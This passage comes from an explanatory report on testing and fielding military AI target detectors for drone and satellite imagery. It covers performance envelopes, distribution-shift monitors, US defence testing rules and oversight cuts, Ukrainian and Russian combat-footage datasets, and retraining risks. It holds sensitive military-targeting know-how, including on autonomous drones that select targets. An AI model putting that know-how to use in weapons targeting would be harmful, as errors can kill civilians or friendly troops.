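A measured recall of 0.84 has a margin of about 0.06, so the true figure could be as low as 0.78. To be reasonably sure of 0.80, testers need a measured recall of at least 0.86. The envelope therefore extends to 50° at 200 metres, 40° at 400 metres and 25° at 800 metres. Three other cells score above 0.80 but do not yet qualify. If the true recall is 0.84, a test with about 320 trucks would be enough to include that cell in the envelope.

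The envelope allows less tilt at higher altitudes. A simpler rule, such as "up to 800 metres and up to 50°", would include steep tilts at 800 metres, where the detector misses a third of the trucks. A real envelope also needs limits on season, light, terrain and target type.

A test result applies only to the set of weights tested. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a network that score equally on standard tests can perform very differently on unfamiliar images, so a retrained model needs a new test, as does one compressed to fit on a drone's computer.

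### Noticing when a model has left its envelope

The simplest monitor compares the drone's recorded altitude and camera angle with the envelope and warns the user when they fall outside it. It is as reliable as the metadata, but it cannot detect changes the drone does not record, such as fresh snow or a new camouflage pattern.

Other monitors look at the image. They compare the features a network calculates from it with the features of the training images, or check whether several networks disagree, and turn the result into a score for unfamiliarity. How well this works depends on how far the new images differ from the old ones. Suppose familiar images have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores follow a bell curve. An alarm threshold of 1.64 would then give false alarms on 5% of familiar images. If a new condition raises the average score without changing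 the spread, and each alarm rule keeps the same 5% rate, the share of new cases it catches would be:

| Rise in average score | Judging one image | Judging the average of 25 independent images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 80% |
| 1 | 26% | over 99% |
| 3 | 91% | over 99% |

A monitor that checks single images would easily detect an infrared image sent to a model built for colour photographs, but it could miss a slightly steeper camera angle. Averaging over several frames detects smaller changes but takes longer. It is also less effective when the frames resemble each other, as frames from one flight do. A correlation of 0.1 between frames lowers the detection rate for a rise of 1 from over 99% to 86%.

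False alarms are a problem when few images come from outside the envelope. If 100 of 10,000 images do, a monitor that catches 91% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 586 alarms, of which fewer than one in six are correct. Users may start to ignore the alarms.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error. In Cody and colleagues' experiment with rotated digits, a monitor that flags unfamiliar pairs of properties would have caught many of the network's failures at 45°, but the network was also wrong on about half of the images the monitor would have passed as normal.

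The only direct check is to have people label some images from actual use. Reviewing the detector's boxes reveals false alarms but not misses, so analysts must also search some whole images. By the earlier arithmetic, they would need about 138 independent objects to measure a recall near 0.9 to within 0.05, which could take weeks where targets are scarce.

### What defence rules require

The most detailed public US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. It covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. It focuses on models trained on labelled examples, including the detectors discussed here, and excludes generative AI.

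The manual requires an independent test set that developers never see. It must represent operational use and include examples unlike the training data, but it may contain synthetic images. Test plans must describe how well the data covers the expected conditions. To judge whether a test is adequate, the manual suggests measuring how far the test data differs from the training data and which combinations of features it lacks. Testers must also gather evidence across the whole range of intended use and assess whether users can understand the system when it leaves its expected performance envelope.

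These rules match much of the recommendations from the experiments, but they leave important choices open. The independent set must have "no common instance" with the training data, but this does not by itself exclude the next frame from the same flight. The manual calls for detecting changes in the incoming data promptly, and for supporting automatic alerts and a return to earlier versions. It sets no minimum for the detection rate, the number of test objects or the score in the worst condition.

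Some of that detail belongs in other documents. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives such guidance for tests during development.

Since then, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has cut the independent office that oversees operational testing from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). His order of 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, cited the office's "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions".

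GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, tracks the effects:

| | Before | After | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) | – |

The GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports the finding that weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". These findings cover all weapons, so they do not show how many image-recognition models went untested.

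Policy has also shifted towards speed. The Pentagon's January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. It creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The board could presumably waive many of the manual's detailed procedures, but not the operational testing that the law requires for major weapons.

A presidential memorandum followed in June 2026. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), it calls for reliable and robust AI but does not name an office to ensure this or direct funding to the work. Kane and Chaudhry focus mainly on generative AI, but a shortage of testers would also affect detectors.

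By February 2026, the department's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts, according to another GAO review (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The independent test office also removed all its public reports from its website, and lawmakers demanded an explanation in August (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

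NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for testing systems within well-defined uses throughout their life, but set no specific test conditions or scores. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

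## How militaries collect varied imagery, and what is known of results in use

Testing can reveal gaps in a training set, but filling them requires the right images. Although armed forces keep most of their image collections secret, contracts, exercises and announcements from the war in Ukraine give some idea of what the collections contain and how well models trained on them work.

### From Project Maven to bulk labelling

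The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find people and objects in drone video. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) later took over much of the project. In 2025, NGA gave Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia, a seven-year contract called Sequoia worth up to $708 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The contract pays for labels to train computer vision models used in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and NGA's part of Maven relies on this work.

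US government users of Foundry, a data platform from the American company Palantir, can send a data set to Enabled Intelligence and receive it back with labels, as Manuel Herranz describes in *Battlefield Data for AI*. Herranz runs Pangeanic, another seller of training data, and is critical of the trade in combat footage.

US drones over Syria and Yemen recorded data that helped developers build the first semi-autonomous military hardware of the late 2010s, according to MIT Technology Review Japan's *戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」*, the Japanese edition of a September 2026 article by Cory Alpert. Western developers also use satellite images, footage of terrain and mock-up targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. A team can film a mock-up from any altitude and angle, but relying on mock-ups carries a risk. In the Archangel experiment, training on too many mannequins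 lowered scores on real people.

American officials have said little in public about how varied the images are, beyond general remarks such as Simpson's criticism of the Air Force model's training data. Public descriptions of Sequoia cover its cost and purpose, but not the altitudes, angles or seasons in the images. Payment terms could greatly affect this variety, because a contractor paid per labelled image earns as much from the thousandth frame of one flight as from the first frame of a new one. Paying contractors to fill gaps in a planning grid would give them a reason to look for new conditions.

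### Footage from the war in Ukraine

Ukraine, Russia and Enabled Intelligence all announced collections of combat footage for training AI in 2026:

| Collection | Contents, according to its owner | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Avengers Labs (Ukraine) | 5 million annotated frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones | Ukrainian companies from August, British companies invited in September |
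| Brave1 Dataroom (Ukraine) | Visual and thermal images of flying targets | Over 100 Ukrainian companies by June |
| Enabled Intelligence (US) | Over 500,000 hours of labelled drone video | Approved users in the US, Ukraine and NATO countries |
| Defence ministry platform (Russia) | Processed video from several types of drone | Over 40 organisations |

Most of the Avengers Labs frames come from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to manage the battle, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry keeps adding new frames. It first announced in March that allies could train drone software on its battlefield data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Developers send their training code to a secure platform, where the training happens, and never receive the footage,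 according to United24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*.

Britain was the first foreign government to join. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the data comes from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors. In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). The Ukrainian ministry anonymises the data and releases it after a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

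The first British projects will provide little evidence about image recognition, because one turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors for guarding bases and the other concerns low-power chips for drones and robots. In late August, Britain was still considering whether to use the data for target identification, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*.

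The Brave1 Dataroom is a separate platform that runs on Palantir's software. Its images of flying targets cover different weather, times of day and sensors, according to the Ukrainian ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. This variety mainly helps interceptor drones find other drones, since a view of a Shahed attack drone against the sky is of little use for finding a truck from above. The total in Alpert's article, over 100 companies and the British government, is for Ukrainian data as a whole and seems to combine the users of both platforms.

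Russia's defence ministry announced its platform in October, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). The ministry listed footage from fixed-wing drones, multirotor drones and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera. It gave no image count or accuracy figures.

The sizes in the table are hard to compare because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. At 30 frames per second, 500,000 hours of video contain 54 billion frames, while 5 million frames would fill only 46 hours, but a well-chosen 5 million could easily show more places, days and vehicles. People cannot have labelled all the video by hand. Labelling just one frame per second of footage, at ten seconds per frame, would take 2,500 annotators a full year. Enabled Intelligence describes the footage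 as labelled and validated, so its staff probably labelled a sample, or software carried their labels from one frame to the next. If software did this, an error in one frame would spread to the frames after it.

Sellers and developers tend to advertise how many hours of video they have. In 2024 Oleksandr Dmitriev, founder of the Ukrainian video system OCHI, told Reuters that it had collected 2 million hours from over 15,000 drone crews since 2022. Dmitriev predicted that an AI given that much video "will become something supernatural". The number of crews is more useful than the total hours, because an average of about 133 hours per crew suggests that the footage came from many separate flights by many people.

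### What the footage covers and lacks

Peter Kant, who runs Enabled Intelligence, told DefenseScoop that its footage includes "every weather condition, every terrain type", but footage of a war in one country can't include them all. After four winters of fighting in Ukraine, it presumably includes plenty of snow. The front runs through farmland, woods and ruined towns, but not desert or jungle. Small drones also usually don't fly in strong wind, heavy rain or icing, so the footage probably contains too little of Ukraine's worst weather.

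None of the announcements lists altitudes or camera angles, although the types of drone give some idea of them. A reconnaissance drone films from a fairly steady height, whereas an FPV drone flies into its target. With the example camera from earlier sections, a 4.5-metre vehicle would grow from 27 pixels long at a distance of 500 metres to 675 pixels at 20 metres. Footage of a single attack can therefore show a vehicle at a 25-fold range of sizes, but it covers only that vehicle, from roughly one side, on one patch of ground.

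Equipment and season can also be correlated in a collection of images. Suppose that tank crews began fitting metal screens against drones one spring. Footage from the previous winter would show many tanks in snow, and footage from that summer many screened tanks, but the collection would contain no screened tanks in snow until the next winter. Separate counts of seasons and equipment would not reveal this gap.

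What crews choose to film can also affect the training data. Ukrainian drone teams upload footage of their strikes, and officials verify it and award points based on the target, Eli Lehrer of the think tank R Street wrote on Techdirt in July 2026. Teams exchange the points for better equipment. If much of the training footage comes from these uploads, it will contain too many valuable targets such as tanks and too few ordinary trucks and empty fields. A detector trained on it might raise many false alarms over empty ground.

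Footage of strikes also mostly shows vehicles that somebody found. A well-hidden truck may appear in the background of hundreds of frames without a label. This harms training and also distorts testing, because a test set labelled by the same crews would count a correct detection of that truck as a false alarm. Herranz adds that the enemy uses decoys and camouflage, and that people may dispute what a strike hit. A crew that destroys a wooden tank may label it as a real one. Herranz therefore recommends recording who made each label, how they verified it and how sure they were.

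Ukraine's data also shows mainly Russian equipment. That suits a NATO army preparing to face Russia, but it would also need images of its own and its allies' vehicles. Without them, the detector might label those vehicles as the most similar Russian type, the kind of error that Shaya's radar networks made.

### Using the footage for satellites or another region

Satellite images differ from drone footage in scale, angle and often sensor. A tank with a 7-metre hull spans about 105 pixels from a drone at 200 metres with the example camera, but only 23 pixels in a satellite image with a GSD of 30 centimetres. Shrinking the drone images can correct the scale but not the angle, which is nearly vertical in most satellite collections. Thermal footage matches even less well, because the heat of a running engine stands out in it but not in a daylight satellite photograph.

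The footage could still help, and a fair test would need three detectors. The first would be trained only on the team's existing satellite images, the second only on Ukrainian footage, and the third on both. The team would test all three on the same satellite images of places not in the training data, with thresholds set to give equal false-alarm rates. If the detectors found 60%, 25% and 72% of the tanks respectively, adding the footage would have improved detection by 12 percentage points, even though the detector trained on footage alone looked almost useless. If the third had found only 60%, the footage would have added nothing, however realistic it was.

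A similar test would work for drones used in another region. The SpaceNet model trained on Atlanta failed in Las Vegas, so good results in Donetsk are weak evidence of good results in the Sahara. Ukraine could run an easier version without foreign images by leaving images from one sector of the front or one winter out of training, then testing the model on them. Failure would be a strong warning, but success would be weaker evidence that the model would work abroad, because the vehicles, cameras and crews' habits would be much the same as in training.

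### Reported accuracy in exercises and at the front

The most detailed public American figures are from October 2021, when Col. Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting for the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, discussed Scarlet Dragon, a bombing exercise that relied on satellite images. He cited a recent test in which a model alone had a precision of 44%, people alone about 85%, and people checking the model's suggestions over 95%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*. The work took about an hour instead of more than five, because the analyst no longer had to search 700 square kilometres.

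These results make a good case for pairing a mediocre detector with a skilled analyst, but precision does not measure how many targets were missed. Suppose the images contained 100 targets and the model marked 159 places, 70 of them correctly, for a precision of 44%. An analyst who approved all 70 and only three of the false alarms would raise precision to 96%. The other 30 targets would still be missed, though a person searching the whole area might have found some of them. O'Callaghan's figures do not include recall, so the faster method may have missed more targets than the slower one. The three percentages also may not all measure the same thing, because O'Callaghan described the last as the ability "to identify what to look for".

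Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's accuracy fell in snow. NGA's models have presumably changed many times since then, so this describes an earlier weakness, not their current performance. It fits the pattern in the experiments, in which a model scores much lower in one condition than its average suggests.

Newer figures come mainly from Ukraine. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence reported that a system trained on Avengers data detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, by day and night, and processes over 100,000 drone video streams a month. This scale is far larger than that of any experiment described so far. The ministry did not explain how it calculated the 70% figure, which could change considerably with a different method.

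Measuring a system's recall, the share of all targets that it finds, requires knowing how many targets there were. Suppose 1,000 targets appear in a set of videos and people mark 800 of them. If the system finds 560 of those 800, its recall appears to be 70%. The 200 that people overlooked are probably harder to see, and if the system finds only 20 of them, its recall across all 1,000 is 58%. Counting targets that no camera filmed would lower the figure further.

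The ministry also gave no results by altitude or angle, and no false alarm rate. One false alarm per stream would mean more than 3,000 a day. That could be tolerable if thousands of drone crews shared them, but not if a small team of analysts had to check them all.

The ministry had earlier said that Avengers spotted 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, according to Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI*. This figure is even harder to use, because it could include the same tank on several days and would rise with the number of drones even if the detector got worse. It therefore can't be used to judge whether the 70% reported in 2026 was an improvement.

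### Why outsiders cannot check the claims

Militaries have a sound reason to keep detailed test results secret. As Herranz points out, such results show an enemy which vehicles a detector can recognise, where its sensors fail and which countermeasures work. A table of recall by altitude, light and terrain would be the most useful evidence for an outside researcher, but it would also help an enemy hide from the system. Even without test results, anyone who obtained the trained weights could learn some of this from them.

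Commercial control adds another barrier. Kant did not disclose where Enabled Intelligence obtained its Ukrainian footage or which defence customers use it. Buyers may learn more under contract, but outsiders cannot tell whether the half-million hours came from thousands of crews or from a few units on one part of the front. *From Drones to Data*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that private military business is shifting from supplying security services towards controlling capabilities and data. A government that rents access to a collection may struggle to repeat a vendor's test, or to retrain the model after the contract ends.

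Owners could disclose a good deal about their footage without releasing it. A buyer would learn much more from a table of the number of separate flights, sites and days for each broad range of altitude and camera angle than from the number of hours. In Ukraine, every developer's code already runs inside the platform, so the ministry could withhold some flights from training, test every company's model on those same flights and give each buyer the results by condition.

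Results go out of date quickly as equipment changes. Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian defence technology, told Euromaidan Press that the country's advantage lies in constantly updating its data as the landscape and Russian technology change. Fairlamb has a financial interest in that view, but it is plausible, because an accuracy figure from six months earlier no longer reflects current conditions if crews have since repainted their vehicles, added screens or switched to a new type of drone.

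### Fielding quickly or proving performance first

Supporters of fast fielding argue that the front is the best test available. Lehrer reports that new Ukrainian designs reach soldiers within about a month of leaving the workbench, and that units send feedback straight to the makers. This describes drones and other equipment in general, but detectors could be improved the same way, with crews sending back footage of a model's errors and soon receiving a retrained version. A long test programme delays the benefits, and conditions may have changed by the time a model is approved.

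The strength of this argument depends on how quickly models go out of date. Suppose that any new model finds 80% of targets on the day its training images end, and that its recall then falls by a fixed amount each month. A fast team releases each model after one month and replaces it a month later, so the average age of its data in use is 1.5 months. One release in ten has a serious fault that the short test misses, and finds only 20% of targets. A careful team tests each model for six months, catches every fault, and uses the model for another six months, so the average age is nine months. Their average recall is:

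fast team = 0.9 × (0.80 − 1.5 × monthly fall) + 0.1 × 0.20

careful team = 0.80 − 9 × monthly fall

| Monthly fall in recall | Fast team | Careful team |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The two teams find equal numbers of targets when recall falls by about 0.008 a month. If recall falls faster, the fast team finds more, despite its faulty releases. These numbers are invented, and the announcements from Ukraine give neither the rate of decline nor the share of faulty models. Still, the calculation shows why a country at war and a country at peace could reasonably choose differently.

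Those who want proof first can reply that average recall is the wrong measure, because a faulty weapon can kill civilians or friendly troops, while a faulty search aid wastes an analyst's time. Good results in the other nine months do not make up for those deaths. Drones with the same weights also share the same faults, so a bad release can make them all fail on the same day.

How much a fault matters depends largely on whether a person checks the output. The Ukrainian ministry describes two common uses for models trained on Avengers data. In one, an operator chooses the target and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight. In the other, the drone enters an area, finds a target by itself and acts on its mission instructions. Success in the first use is little evidence of readiness for the second, because a model that can follow one object as it grows in the image may not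 be able to search unfamiliar ground without mistaking a tractor for a tank.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the American think tank CSIS, reports that people still play a critical part in decisions to attack. That supports fielding systems quickly for now. But British officials especially want proposals for systems that keep working when communications fail, and an operator cannot check the target of a drone that has lost contact. The case for proving performance before fielding is much stronger for those systems.

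An army at peace also lacks the daily footage needed to correct a detector quickly. If it sends a detector to a new region, the first weeks of fighting will come before any retraining, so the detector will depend on imagery its developers collected or simulated in advance. Buying access to Ukrainian footage does not solve this problem, because the updates would reflect changes in Ukraine rather than in the new region.

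### How retraining can go wrong

Retraining a model on labels from its own detections can make it worse at finding the objects it already misses. Suppose 100 trucks appear in a week's video, 30 of them under trees. The model finds the 70 in the open, crews confirm them, and the software adds the frames to the training set. The 30 trucks under trees have no labels, so the next version learns to treat them as background. Its score on the confirmed trucks may rise while it becomes worse at finding hidden ones. To prevent this, annotators have to search some of the footage without seeing the model's boxes.

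A network trained only on the latest footage may get worse at recognising vehicles in conditions that footage doesn't show. After a summer of training on images of green fields, for example, it may lose some of its ability to recognise vehicles in snow, because training no longer corrects its mistakes on snowy images. Engineers can mix older images into each round of training to limit this loss. They also need to keep a set of winter test images and use it in summer.

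Each new version needs a comparison with the last one, and running both on the same objects makes that cheaper. Suppose the results for 1,000 independent trucks are:

| | New model finds truck | New model misses truck |
|---|---|---|
| Old model finds truck | 780 | 40 |
| Old model misses truck | 60 | 120 |

Recall rises from 0.82 to 0.84. Only the 100 trucks on which the models disagree affect this difference, which has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Testing each model on a separate set of 1,000 trucks would give a margin of 3.3 points, too wide to detect the improvement.

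Before release, the team should examine the 40 trucks that the new model lost. If they are spread across all conditions, the new version is probably better overall. If 30 of them come from high altitude, crews who fly high should keep the old version until the team finds the cause. A team can also run the new model in the background on live video for a few days while crews continue to rely on the old one. With 100,000 streams a month, Ukraine could collect thousands of disagreements between the two models this way, and annotators could check a random sample from each altitude with little delay to the release.
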